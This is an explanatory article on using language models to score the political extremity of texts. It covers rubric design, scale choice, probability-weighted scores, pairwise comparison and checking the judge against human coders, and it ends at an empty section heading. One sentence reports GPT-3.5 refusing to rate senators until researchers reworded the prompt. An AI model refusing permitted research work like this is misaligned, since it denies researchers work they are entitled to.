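# Language models as judges of political extremity and their rating biases

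## What a language model does when it scores political extremity

Researchers who study politics often need to measure how far a text, such as a speech, party programme, post or chatbot answer, is from the political centre. People used to read and rate the texts, but since about 2023 researchers have increasingly used large language models. These are the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and they produce text by computing which words are likely to come next. The model receives the political text and a rubric, the written instructions that define what to score and what each point on the scale means, and returns a score. Researchers call a model used this way a judge.

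An invented case is small enough to follow by hand. A leaflet has three sentences:

> Nobody needs a second home while families sleep in cars. The state should take over every house that has stood empty for a year and rent it out at cost. The council meets on Tuesday at seven.

The rubric reads:

> Score the position this sentence takes on housing policy from -5 (far left) to +5 (far right). 0 is halfway between the country's two largest parties. Score the position, not the tone. If the sentence takes no position, return "NA". Reply with a JSON object that has one key, "score".

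A short program sends the sentences to the judge one at a time, and the judge returns -2, -4 and "NA". The program drops the "NA" and averages the other two scores, which gives the leaflet a score of -3, three points to the left of zero.

### From prompt to number

In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2024) gave models the text of a tweet by a member of the US Congress and asked them to place it on a scale from 0 ("Extremely left") to 100 ("Extremely right"). They instructed the models to answer "NA" if the tweet had no political content and to return only a JSON object, which a program can read reliably. For party manifestos, they had the model score each sentence separately, then averaged the scores, leaving out sentences for which it returned no number.

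To produce a score, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a digit. Le Mens and Gallego set the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters the choice, to zero, so the model always picks the most likely token. This makes the output nearly repeatable but discards the rest of the distribution. If a model assigns probability 0.5 to a score of 4, 0.3 to 3 and 0.2 to 2, it returns 4, although the probability-weighted mean is 3.3. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found that the weighted mean was the better measure on three sets of political texts.

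Next the program has to find the number in the output, and sometimes there isn't one. When O'Hagan and Schein (2024), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5 to place US senators on a left-right scale, the model often refused until they added a few lines saying that the task was subjective and the answers were only for research. Each refusal leaves a score missing, and if refusals are more common for the most radical texts, the average of the remaining scores will make the full set look less extreme than it was.

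Texts that take no position raise a similar problem, and their scores depend on the rubric. The prompt for rating US news in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) assigns the neutral midpoint to absent, balanced, mixed and unclear evidence alike. Under that rule, the leaflet's line about the council meeting scores 0 instead of "NA", which moves the leaflet's average from -3 to -2 even though its politics have not changed. The difference hardly matters in a study that only measures which side a text is on, but in a study of extremity, neutral padding would make a text score as more moderate.

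Averaging sentence scores can also obscure a document's most extreme demand. The leaflet's demand scored -4, but the milder complaint before it brought the average to -3. The mean describes the typical sentence, while someone worried about radical proposals may care more about the most extreme one. A researcher can also send the whole document in one prompt. Using 2024 models, Le Mens and Gallego found that this gave worse results for manifestos but not noticeably worse results for batches of senators' tweets, and they made no firm recommendation.

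### Extremity as a distance

The leaflet's -3 is a signed score: it shows side and distance together. Extremity is the distance alone, measured from a stated reference point. If s is the position of the text and m the reference point, then

extremity = |s - m|

The result is called a folded score because one half of the scale is folded onto the other, so -4 and +4 both become 4 when m is 0. Folding removes the text's lean, which is the side of m it falls on. The only difficult part of the formula is choosing m. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* that political neutrality has no agreed definition, which is why political scientists tend to avoid calling a departure from it "bias".

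Their own data show how much the choice of reference point can matter. They put answers to 46 policy questions from a large US election survey on a scale where strong Democrats average 0 and strong Republicans average 1. The median voter is at about 0.30. Measured from 0.5, the midpoint between the two partisan groups, the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican are equally extreme. Measuring from the median voter is equally correct, but it puts the average strong Republican 0.70 away and the average strong Democrat 0.30 away.

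Aldahoul and colleagues found the same dependence on the comparison group when they used 43 language models' own answers to place the models beside three groups of Americans. Most of the models looked moderate compared with Supreme Court justices but strikingly liberal compared with voters, and some stood further left than the average strong Democrat. The questions also differed (court cases for the justices, survey items for the voters), so the comparison group doesn't explain the whole contrast, but calling a model "moderate" is still meaningless without saying which group it is being compared with.

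A reference point can also move while the texts stay the same. Bafumi and Herron (2010), in *Leapfrog Representation and Extremism*, estimated the positions of American voters and members of Congress on a common scale. The median member of the House was more conservative than the median voter in the 109th Congress and more liberal in the 110th. A researcher who measures from the median legislator would therefore find that an unchanged right-wing speech had become more extreme after one election, even if its distance from the median voter had not changed.

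How extreme a position is depends on the country. "Private citizens should not own handguns" is a radical demand in the United States but has been, with narrow exceptions, the law in Great Britain since 1997. Neither country's scale is wrong, but if a rubric doesn't name the country, the judge's training data determines which scale it applies. Some scales are built around a national party system. In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) wrote seven concrete policies for each of twelve issues, with the typical Democratic position at 3, the typical Republican one at 5, and policies that very few members of Congress support at the ends. This gives "extreme" a concrete meaning but ties it to the US parties of one period. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares the answers of 66 language models with the Swiss parliament. On average the models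 were closest to two centre parties, the Green Liberals and The Centre, but all of them were well away from the parliament's average. Even within one country, then, where the centre lies can depend on whether it is defined by the centre parties or by the average.

By this definition, a correct ranking is also not enough to judge extremity. If a judge puts four texts in the right order from left to right, we still need the spacing and the position of m to tell which of the two end texts is more extreme. Models may be worse at placing texts on a scale than at ordering them. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested models on party positions in Japan and South Korea, with expert-coded manifestos as the answer key. The models beat the best fixed answer by more than a factor of two when ordering four parties, but did worse than the fixed answer when placing a single party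 on the same scale. This result is only a warning here, because the study tested what models know about parties rather than how they score a text in front of them.

A constant error similarly distorts extremity scores. If a judge places every text one point too far to the right, its signed scores still correlate perfectly with the true ones. But with m at 0, a text that belongs at -3 gets an extremity score of 2, while an equally extreme text that belongs at +3 gets a 4.

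### When to fold

Most studies average something, and the result depends on whether the folding happens before or after. For any set of scores

|mean(s) - m| ≤ mean(|s - m|)

and the two sides are equal only when no two scores lie on opposite sides of m. A speaker who wants to nationalise the banks (-4) and to close the borders entirely (+4) has an average position of 0. Fold first, and the average extremity is 4.

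Broockman criticized much survey research for looking only at averages, which made Americans look more moderate than their individual answers. In his data, about 30% of Americans gave one of the two most left-wing answers on the typical issue, yet almost nobody had an average that far left. *Moderates* (2022) replied with a statistical method that separates real centrists from inattentive respondents and from people whose views do not fit a single left-right line. It concludes that most people with mixed answers are genuine centrists, though almost 30% of respondents belong in the other two groups. Aldahoul and colleagues side with a later analysis that attributes the finding about centrists to the statistical model used. This dispute about voters remains open, but there is less to argue about with texts, because a researcher who has the sentence scores can calculate both the average and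 how extreme the individual sentences are.

A score near the middle can also mean there is very little signal. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested language models on a political questionnaire, and one very small model scored near the centre because its answers were close to chance.

One should average repeated scores of the same text before folding them, but fold scores of different texts before averaging. The order matters for repeated scores because they contain noise. Suppose a text belongs exactly at 0 and two runs of the judge return -1 and +1. Averaging first gives 0, which is right, whereas folding first gives 1, because the errors add up instead of cancelling. Moderate texts are affected most. Sentences from one document fall between the two cases, because their scores differ both through noise and because the author holds different positions on different subjects.

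### Qualities that resemble extremity

A language model told only to rate "how extreme" a text is may respond to several things at once, most obviously its tone. A measured paper that proposes transferring all farmland to the state over twelve years belongs near the extreme end of the scale. An abusive text can defend the status quo: "Only a brain-dead crook would touch the current tax rates. Leave them exactly where they are." Hostility therefore deserves its own score, and researchers have measured it separately. One of the datasets that Licht and colleagues used consists of 935 campaign advertisements from the 2008 US Senate elections. Trained online workers had compared the advertisements in pairs for how negative they were about the candidates, with no question about policy.

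Rubrics for other purposes often combine position and tone. The rubric in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of encyclopedia articles, lists eight features of a neutral article, including taking no side, not exaggerating fringe views and avoiding judgemental language. This is a sensible description of neutrality, but it would fail as a measure of extremity, because a low score could come from a radical position or a rude adjective, and readers couldn't tell which.

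Researchers can also mistake party loyalty for extremity, and this mistake is well documented in research on Congress. The standard method infers members' positions from roll-call votes. It ranked the Squad, six outspoken progressive Democrats in the House, between 56th and 187th most liberal. They had sometimes voted against their own party's bills, apparently because the bills did not go far enough, which the method counted as moderation. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, fitted a model that allows for protest votes when at least 90% of the majority party votes yes. In the new estimates, the six were among the seven most liberal members of the House. Jared Golden, who also broke with the party, remained its most moderate member. Democrats at either end of the party could therefore say "I voted against my party's bill", and a judge needs the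 reason for the vote to score that statement.

Populism sets the people against a corrupt elite, and it has no fixed position on the left-right scale. The sentence "They have all sold you out, every one of them, whatever colour they wear" is angry but contains no policy. A model using a left-right rubric can only answer "NA" or give it a middle score, and the middle score would be misleading. Surveys of people have the same problem. *Extremism at the center* (2025) warns that people who choose the midpoint of a left-right scale may include populists as well as moderates, and recommends measuring populist beliefs separately.

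Support for violence is a separate scale from the extremity of a political goal, because it concerns the means of reaching that goal. Someone who writes that whoever moves the bus stop deserves a brick through the window holds an ordinary view on bus stops. A pacifist can want to abolish private property. Many people would call the first writer the extremist, which is reasonable in everyday English.

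*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeats the coding from 14 political science papers with 13 models, three trained coders and 165 crowd workers. The models disagreed with one another on largely the same texts as the people did. Where the original instructions were vague, clearer ones reduced disagreement among both the people and the more capable models. So if two judges differ about the rude defender of current tax rates, the rubric is the first thing to check.

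### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures the right thing. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable, but it gives the wrong weight.

The simplest way to check a judge's reliability is to have it score the same texts twice and compare the results. Validity is harder to check because no single test can establish it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) takes a list of validity's components from the social sciences, and several apply directly to extremity scores. Content validity means that the rubric covers everything that belongs to extremity as the researcher has defined it. Convergent validity means that the scores agree with other measures, such as surveys of experts. Predictive validity means that the scores predict things that extremity ought to predict, such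 as how a legislator votes. Each of these is a matter of degree and holds for a particular use. Le Mens and Gallego's scores correlated above 0.90 with several benchmarks, but they still advise validating again when the subject changes.

Good reliability can hide poor validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and must change when a small edit does. The paper tested seven judges in four domains. Where stability was high, it averaged 0.945, while responsiveness to real changes was 0.319. The test was not specific to extremity, but it is easy to apply there. Replacing "crook" with "colleague" in the tax text should not change the score, but replacing "every house that has stood empty for a year" with "every house" in the leaflet should.

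Agreement among several judges doesn't remove the problem either. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents in which a judge of factual accuracy marked agents down for merely reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error when their labels went through the same scoring, because the error came from the question they were asked. It affected one of the compared conditions more than the other, so it produced a false difference between them as well as noise. An extremity rubric that picks up rudeness would likewise produce a false difference between two parties whose politicians differ in manners.

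A reliability coefficient can be low even when a judge makes no errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) works through a case in which a common coefficient comes out at 0.52, which would seem to indicate a mediocre judge. An error-free judge would have produced the same value, because it depended largely on the set of responses. Having the judge score the same texts again is a more direct test of its reliability.

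### From expert coders to chatbots

People were placing political texts on scales long before language models did. In the best-known programme, the Manifesto Project, experts have coded nearly 4,000 party manifestos from more than 50 countries, dating back to 1945. One expert assigns each sentence of a manifesto to one of 56 categories, and researchers use the results to calculate a widely used left-right score. Recoding all the manifestos with several experts per text would cost too much, and when several experts coded the same documents in experiments, they agreed poorly.

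Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, split 18 British manifestos from 1987 to 2010 into 18,263 sentences and showed them to paid online workers in random order, without the party's name. Workers marked each sentence as economic policy, social policy or neither, then placed it on a five-point scale. Experts did the same task as a benchmark and often disagreed. For about 65% of the sentences in the 1987 and 1997 manifestos, six experts were not unanimous even about the policy area. Yet the experts' average scores correlated at 0.91 with independent expert surveys on economic policy, and the crowd's results matched the experts'. Averaging over a large enough group cancels individual errors, provided that the readers don't all err in the same direction. Repeated runs of a single language model don't meet this condition well, because they share the same slant.

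Early attempts with language models used different methods. Ornstein and colleagues had GPT-3 classify manifesto sentences as conservative or liberal and used the difference between the two probabilities as the position. That difference reflects how clearly a sentence belongs to one side rather than how extreme it is, since a mild sentence can be unmistakably conservative. In 2023 Wu and colleagues asked models which of two politicians stood further to one side and computed a scale from many such comparisons. O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT-4 directly for a number from -10 to +10. A tweet calling for bold action on the climate scored roughly -3 to -5, and the model declined to score a tweet that only announced a run for re-election. Le Mens and Gallego developed this direct question into the routine of asking for scores and averaging them.

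In more recent work, researchers give the model whole documents. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, had models summarise what a manifesto says on each of six policy areas and then score the position. Scores from a rerun three months later correlated above 0.95 with the first set, and agreement with expert surveys was typically between 0.87 and 0.92. The models' scores diverged from the experts' on decentralisation. Parties tend to leave unpopular positions on that subject out of their manifestos, so the experts knew of positions that the models could not find in the text.

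## Writing the rubric and choosing the scale

The leaflet's rubric gave a scale and a midpoint, but no description of a -3, no instructions for scoring a sentence that only makes sense after the one before it, and no reason for using negative numbers. A researcher still gets scores from a rubric with these gaps, but has no record of how the judge handled them.

### What the rubric has to settle

A rubric can cover politics as a whole or one subject at a time. A single left-right score can hide two strong positions, as with the speaker who wants to nationalise the banks and close the borders. Le Mens and Gallego used separate prompts to score manifestos on economic and social policy. The audit in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* gives each of 1,394 politicians nine expert-coded scores, including economic stance, secularism and commitment to free elections.

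Separate scores can be combined afterwards. To pick out people with strong views, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) takes their positions on an economic axis (x) and a social axis (y) and computes the distance from the centre:

extremity = √(x² + y²)

The formula gives a score of 5 to a text at -4 on the economy and +3 on social policy, whereas the plain average of the two scores is -0.5. It assumes that one point on either axis is equally far from the centre. Being off-centre on more axes also raises the score, so with four axes, a text at 2 on each scores the same as a text at 4 on one and 0 on the rest. Whether those two texts should score the same depends on what the researcher means by extremity.

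The rubric in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* has the model score five dimensions (parties and politicians, the economy, social values, law and order, and equality between groups) and then give a final score that is explicitly not their average, so nobody can work out how much each dimension counted. The dimension for parties and politicians also treats praise for a party as evidence of leaning, which suits that rubric's purpose. An extremity rubric should leave party praise out, because "Vote Republican on Tuesday" leans right without asking for anything radical. For extremity, it seems safer to ask about one dimension per prompt and combine the scores with a published formula.

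The points on the scale need labels, and adverbs make poor ones because they are ambiguous. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three volunteers rated texts from -3 (extreme left-leaning) to +3 (extreme right-leaning), judging "how pronounced that lean is". One rater may judge how far left a text is, and another how obviously left it is. Labels that name policies, like the seven that Broockman wrote for each issue, don't have this ambiguity.

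There is little evidence that fuller labels make a judge more accurate. When Le Mens and Gallego added long definitions of left and right to their prompts, agreement with experts stayed about the same. Licht and colleagues added example texts chosen to mark particular points on the scale, but these did not consistently outperform five examples picked at random. Labels are more useful for defining what a score of 3 means, so that human coders can apply the same scale and readers can disagree with it.

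A text without political content should get "NA", and a text that argues for a centrist position should get the midpoint. Models differ a great deal in how readily they use "NA". In Le Mens and Gallego's test of 899 tweets from members of Congress, GPT-4 Turbo scored 469 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 891. Both models date from 2024, but the averages of any two judges are hard to compare when they cover different sets of tweets. Human raters had also chosen "Not Applicable" more often for the tweets that the models skipped, which suggests that the skipping was not arbitrary. Models can still choose a neutral option for texts that take a side. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) found that three small models overused the label "none" on tweets about abortion. The share of "NA" answers is therefore worth reporting for each party and each judge.

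The last decision is how much text to score at a time. Scoring single sentences keeps the most radical demand visible, while scoring a whole document gives the judge context but leaves it to decide how much each part counts. Le Mens and Gallego got weaker results from whole manifestos on social policy and on differences between manifestos of the same party, but lost little on economic policy overall. They suspect that part of the advantage of single sentences came from the benchmark, because the human coders had also worked sentence by sentence. If so, the judge should read the same unit as the people whose scores it will be checked against. Some sentences can't be understood alone ("We will reverse all of it within a year"), so a reasonable compromise is to score one sentence while showing the two or three before it.

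### Signed scores, direct scores and sixteen scales

A researcher can ask the model for a signed left-right score and take its absolute value later, or ask directly how extreme the text is, say from 0 to 10. Asking directly saves a step but doesn't record which side the text is on, so the researcher can't check whether the model places everything a little too far to the right.

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* shows that the choice of numbers on a rating scale affects the results. The researchers built 16 scales by varying whether decimals were allowed, how many points the range had (3, 5, 11 or 21), and whether the numbers were signed (such as -5 to +5) or unsigned (such as 0 to 10). Five current models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, scored 1,700 sentences from US news for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity.

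To compare scales, the researchers converted each score r on a scale from a to b into a normalized score between 0 and 1:

z = (r - a) / (b - a)

A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.75, and so does a +1 on a scale from -2 to +2. A judge unaffected by the choice of numbers would give a text the same z on both. The researchers compared 40 pairs of scales that differed in only one element and measured how far the average text's z moved. They also divided the range into equal thirds (left, centre and right for politics) and counted the texts that changed category.

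Across the three tasks, changing one element moved scores by about 0.10, or a full point on a scale from 0 to 10. The shift was 0.098 for the format, 0.098 for the range and 0.085 for the sign. About a fifth of all texts changed category. Ratings of political leaning were more stable than average, with 13% to 15% of sentences changing category, compared with 8% to 10% of film reviews and 29% to 40% of comments rated for toxicity.

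Folding the scale at its midpoint of 0.5 makes such shifts more serious. Extremity then runs only from 0 to 0.5, so a shift of 0.10 is a fifth of the available range.

A detailed rubric barely changed how sensitive the judge was to the scale. The researchers ran every test both with a bare instruction and with a detailed rubric written for the task (for political leaning, the five-dimension rubric described above), and the sensitivity differed by less than 0.01. More reasoning didn't help much either. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning level on the three open models reduced the shifts by 0.006 to 0.016.

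For political leaning, the rubric also lowered agreement with the dataset's labels, from an average macro-F1 of 0.56 to 0.51. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the left, centre and right categories. The drop occurred with every model and every scale, but it is hard to interpret because the dataset's labels describe the outlet that published the sentence, not the sentence itself. A neutral sentence about a film festival counts as "right" if a conservative outlet printed it, and a judge that relies only on the text will be marked wrong. The experiment tests the effect of breaking the rating into five dimensions. It doesn't test the effect of labelling the scale points, because the bare instruction and the rubric used the same labels for them.

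Agreement also fell as whole-number scales grew longer, from 0.58 with 3 points to 0.48 with 21. Some of this drop may come from how scores are normalized. On a 3-point scale, a slightly left-wing sentence has to be rated "left" or "neutral", while on a scale from -10 to +10 it can get a -3, which normalizes to 0.35 and falls in the middle third.

Of the three constructs, only toxicity runs from none to a lot, while leaning and sentiment run between two opposites. Toxicity ratings also differed most between signed scales, which include negative numbers, and unsigned ones. With decimals allowed, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the top third on signed scales but only 12% to 22% on unsigned ones. They appeared to read 0 as "not toxic" wherever it fell on the scale. If a judge gives a mildly toxic comment a 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, the rating normalizes to 0.2, in the bottom third.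 On a scale from -5 to +5, the same 2 normalizes to 0.7, in the top third, because half the scale lies below zero and has no meaning for toxicity. People showed a similar tendency in a 1991 survey experiment that the researchers cite. Respondents avoided the lower half of a scale more often when its numbers were negative, because they took a negative number to mean the opposite of a quality rather than its absence.

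Extremity is also one-ended when the rating doesn't record left or right. A researcher who asks for it directly should therefore use a scale that starts at 0 and define 0 as the reference point. The experiment didn't test extremity, and toxicity was its only one-ended construct, so toxicity ratings may have been unstable for other reasons. Still, the left-right question is the better default because it was steadier in this test and also records the side.

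The number of points is less settled. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the students and the models was highest from 0 to 5 (0.853, where 1 is perfect), slightly lower from 0 to 100 (0.840) and lowest from 0 to 10 (0.805). None of the six benchmarks was about political leaning, and the best scale varied between them, with 0 to 10 giving the highest agreement for judging chatbot conversations. The results are a reason to doubt the habit of scoring out of ten, but they don't establish that 0 to 5 is the right scale for politics. A less expensive safeguard is to rescore a few hundred texts on a second scale and check whether a study's main finding still holds.

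### A rubric to start from

The following rubric puts these choices together for the housing leaflet. The researcher fills in the brackets.

> Score the position that the sentence marked TEXT takes on housing policy in [country] in [year]. Use the sentences before it only as context.
>
> 1 = end private ownership of housing
> 3 = greatly extend state control, for example by taking over empty homes or freezing all rents
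> 5 = halfway between the current housing programmes of [party A] and [party B]
> 7 = greatly reduce the state's role, for example by selling most public housing or lifting all rent limits
> 9 = end every public role in housing, including subsidies and planning rules
>
> Use 2, 4, 6 and 8 for positions in between.
>
> Score what the author wants done, not how politely or angrily the author puts it. Ignore praise or criticism of parties and politicians. If the author reports someone else's view, score only the author's own position. If the sentence takes no position on housing policy, answer NA. If it argues for a middle position, answer 5.
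>
> Answer only with a single digit or NA.

Subtracting 5 from each answer gives a signed score from -4 to +4, and dropping the sign gives the extremity. The scale avoids negative numbers because many models produce "-4" as two tokens, the minus sign and then the digit, which makes the probabilities behind the score harder to use. Licht and colleagues similarly chose a scale from 1 to 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into separate tokens.

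The leaflet's demand that the state take over homes left empty for a year matches the label for 3 almost word for word, which puts it halfway from the midpoint to the left end. Under the earlier rubric, which only called the end "far left", the same sentence scored -4 out of 5, four-fifths of the way. Its score is less extreme now because the new rubric puts something more radical at the left end. Extremity scores from two studies aren't comparable if their rubrics put different policies at the ends, even if both use nine points.

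### When tone stands in for politics

The instruction to ignore tone addresses a weakness that researchers have measured. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, used 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides, a company that rates media bias, had labelled left, centre or right. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B labelled the same articles. Chatterjee also had Llama rate how positively each article spoke about its topics, to measure how much a more positive tone towards a topic moves the label after allowing for which topics appear in the article.

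On openly partisan topics, tone shifted the experts' and the models' labels in the same direction. Warmer words about Donald Trump went with labels further to the right, and warmer words about Barack Obama went with labels further to the left. Across such topics, the effects were roughly two to three times as large in the two models as in the experts. For example, with left coded as 0 and right as 2, one standard deviation of extra warmth towards Trump moved the experts' labels by 0.043 and Llama's by 0.106.

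The more worrying result concerns topics about elections and campaigns, which have no obvious political side. More positive coverage moved GPT-4o-mini's labels to the right by 0.034 and Llama's by 0.056. The experts' shift was 0.016, too small to distinguish from zero. Chatterjee suggests that the models fall back on surface cues when a text has little political content. An extremity study contains many such texts, and the error would be systematic, moving the scores of a party with a cheerful campaign away from those of a party with a grim one.

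GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on the experts' labels came close to the experts, with a shift of 0.045 for Trump and 0.009 for elections and campaigns. Agreement with the labels was a poor guide to how much a model exaggerated tone, since GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning agreed with the experts less often than Llama did but exaggerated less.

Both models in the study date from 2024, and no person checked Llama's sentiment ratings. The prompt asked only for a label and didn't warn about tone, so the study doesn't show whether a warning in the rubric would fix the problem. A researcher can test this by changing only the tone of about fifty texts, as in the swap of "crook" for "colleague", and checking whether the scores stay the same.

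### Getting more out of a score than one digit

Even with a well-written rubric, a language model tends to give the same few scores repeatedly. Licht and colleagues asked five open models from 2024 to score political texts from 1 to 9. The texts were 334 survey answers about immigration, rated for fear; the 935 campaign advertisements, rated for negativity; and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, rated for grandstanding. The scores clustered on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8, although comparisons by people had spread them across the whole range. Part of the cause may be that some numbers are more common in training text. In one large collection, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent".

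Bunching matters more for extremity than for ranking. If the judge has only two favourite numbers on the left, a party's radical and very radical proposals end up equally extreme. (Whether scores also cover too narrow a range is a separate question.)

The probability-weighted mean recovers some of the finer differences:

score = Σ n · P(n) / Σ P(n)

Here n runs over the points from 1 to 9, and P(n) is the probability that the model's next token is that digit. The division is needed because some probability goes to other tokens, such as the start of "NA". Take two sentences for which the judge's most likely answer is 7:

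| | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Other tokens | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 7.25 |
| Sentence B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 6.75 |

For sentence A, the sum is 0.72 + 3.36 + 2.88 = 6.96, and dividing by 0.96 gives 7.25. Both sentences get the same single-digit score, but their weighted scores differ by half a point.

The formula can give a misleading score in two cases. If most of the probability is on "NA", the weighted score is based on ratings the judge was unlikely to give, and the result should remain "NA". If the probability is split evenly between 2 and 8, the weighted score is 5 and the folded score is 0, so a sentence that the judge rates as either far left or far right is scored as moderate. Irony can cause this split, so a person should read such sentences.

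The improvement that Licht and colleagues found from weighting shrinks when a model puts almost all its probability on one digit. Llama 3.3 70B did this, so its weighted scores stayed as bunched as the unweighted ones. Written reasoning before the score can have the same effect, because the reasoning already settles which digit the model will give.

Many commercial providers return only some of the probabilities, or none. When *MORABLES* (2025) came out, OpenAI's interface showed the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, while those for Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several reasoning models showed none. Licht and colleagues found that GPT-4o's list lacked at least one of the nine digits for more than 90% of texts. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which covers judges of images and text, uses a simple fix. It gives every missing digit a probability of 0.00001, which is too small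 to disturb the average. The same paper warns that a model's written reasoning may contain other digits ("Step 2"), so the program must read the probabilities at the final score, not at the first number in the output.

If the provider shows no probabilities, the simplest substitute is to run the same prompt many times and average the answers. Each run draws one score from the hidden distribution. If single answers typically vary by about 0.8 points around their mean, the average of 20 runs will typically be within 0.2 points of the true mean. This requires some randomness, so the temperature can't be zero. Users can no longer choose the temperature for several recent models. Google ignores custom temperatures for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and OpenAI tells users to leave the setting out when reasoning is on.

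A researcher can also ask the model to write down a probability for each score, an approach that *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) explores for ratings of academic work. But the model generates these figures as text, so they may not match its internal probabilities. To get the internal probabilities, a researcher can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and read the probability of every token.

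### Asking which of two texts is further along

Pairwise comparison avoids scale numbers altogether. The judge reads two texts and picks the one that is more extreme, or further to the right. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a score for each text. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives text i a score z and sets the probability that it beats text j at

P(i beats j) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_i) + exp(z_j))

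Only the difference between the two scores matters. Suppose the judge rates text A further right than text B in three comparisons out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is ln 3, or about 1.1, above B's. If the judge rates B further right than text C equally often, B's score is also about 1.1 above C's. A is then about 2.2 above C, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The model therefore predicts that the judge would rate A further right than C in nine comparisons out of ten, even if it never saw that pair.

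The scores have no natural zero, so software usually sets the average score to 0, which here gives A +1.1, B 0 and C -1.1. If all three texts come from a far-left party, B is still far left despite its score of 0. To measure extremity, the researcher has to include texts whose position is known, such as passages from the programmes of the two main parties, and measure distances from them. The difficulty remains if the researcher asks directly which text is "more extreme", because the judge then has to decide how a far-left text compares with a far-right one.

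A text that wins all its comparisons has no finite Bradley-Terry score, because a higher score would always fit the results better. Statisticians therefore add a penalty that pulls such scores back towards the rest. The most extreme texts are the most likely to win every time, so their measured extremity depends partly on the strength of the penalty the researcher chose. It helps to record the probability of each choice instead of only the verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) likewise says that a judge's single yes-or-no answer discards most of the ranking information in its probabilities.

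Pairwise comparison takes far more prompts than pointwise scoring. The 935 advertisements form 436,645 possible pairs, but not all of them are needed, and the human coders had compared 9,489, about 20 for each advertisement. Licht and colleagues ran each of these pairs in four versions because the order of the texts can sway the judge. This required nearly 38,000 prompts, compared with 935 for pointwise scoring.

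Comparisons took extra prompts but ranked the texts better than plain scores from 1 to 9, as they usually do with human coders. Probability-weighted scores, with five worked examples in the prompt, did as well as comparisons or better. For Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the larger models, the weighted scores had a rank correlation with the human results of 0.87 on fear of immigration, 0.92 on negativity and 0.66 on grandstanding, compared with 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56 for comparisons.

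Extremity depends on distances as well as ranks, and the results for distances are less clear. With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the same model's typical error on grandstanding was 0.29 for weighted scores and 0.19 for comparisons. Comparisons were also slightly closer to the human scores on fear of immigration, but slightly further off on negativity. The benchmark may favour comparisons, because the human scores also came from a Bradley-Terry model. Models that rank texts about equally well can also differ in the size of their errors. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B had similar rank correlations for the advertisements (0.89 and 0.91), but Llama's errors were more than twice as large (0.29 against 0.13). A researcher who chooses a judge for an extremity study by rank correlation alone could therefore easily pick one with large errors.

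A researcher who already has human comparisons can use a much smaller language model as the judge. Licht and colleagues trained one, DeBERTa-v3-large, to give the higher score to whichever text people had chosen in each pair. The trained model scores texts one at a time. With 1,000 training pairs, it reached rank correlations of 0.83, 0.88 and 0.70 on the three datasets, compared with 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 for the best prompted models. With 2,000 pairs, it outperformed the best prompted models on fear and grandstanding. Today's prompted models may do better than the ones tested.

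A model trained this way reproduces its coders' reading of the question, mistakes included. If coders pick the angrier text when asked for the more radical one, a small model will learn to do the same from a thousand examples. To check the human comparisons, Licht and colleagues took 60 pairs of immigration answers on which the human-based scores and a prompted model's scores strongly disagreed. Four people judged the pairs afresh without knowing which method had produced which order. Where the four had a clear joint preference, they agreed with the language model in all but one case. Two of the four had co-written the paper, and the pairs were unusually hard.

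## Comparing the judge with trained human coders

To check a judge, researchers train people to apply the same rubric to a sample of the texts it rated. They measure how well the coders agree with each other, and then how well the judge agrees with the coders. Recent studies of political text mostly report agreement on left-right scores, but a judge that passes this test on those scores can still be useless for measuring extremity.

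### Drawing the sample and training the coders

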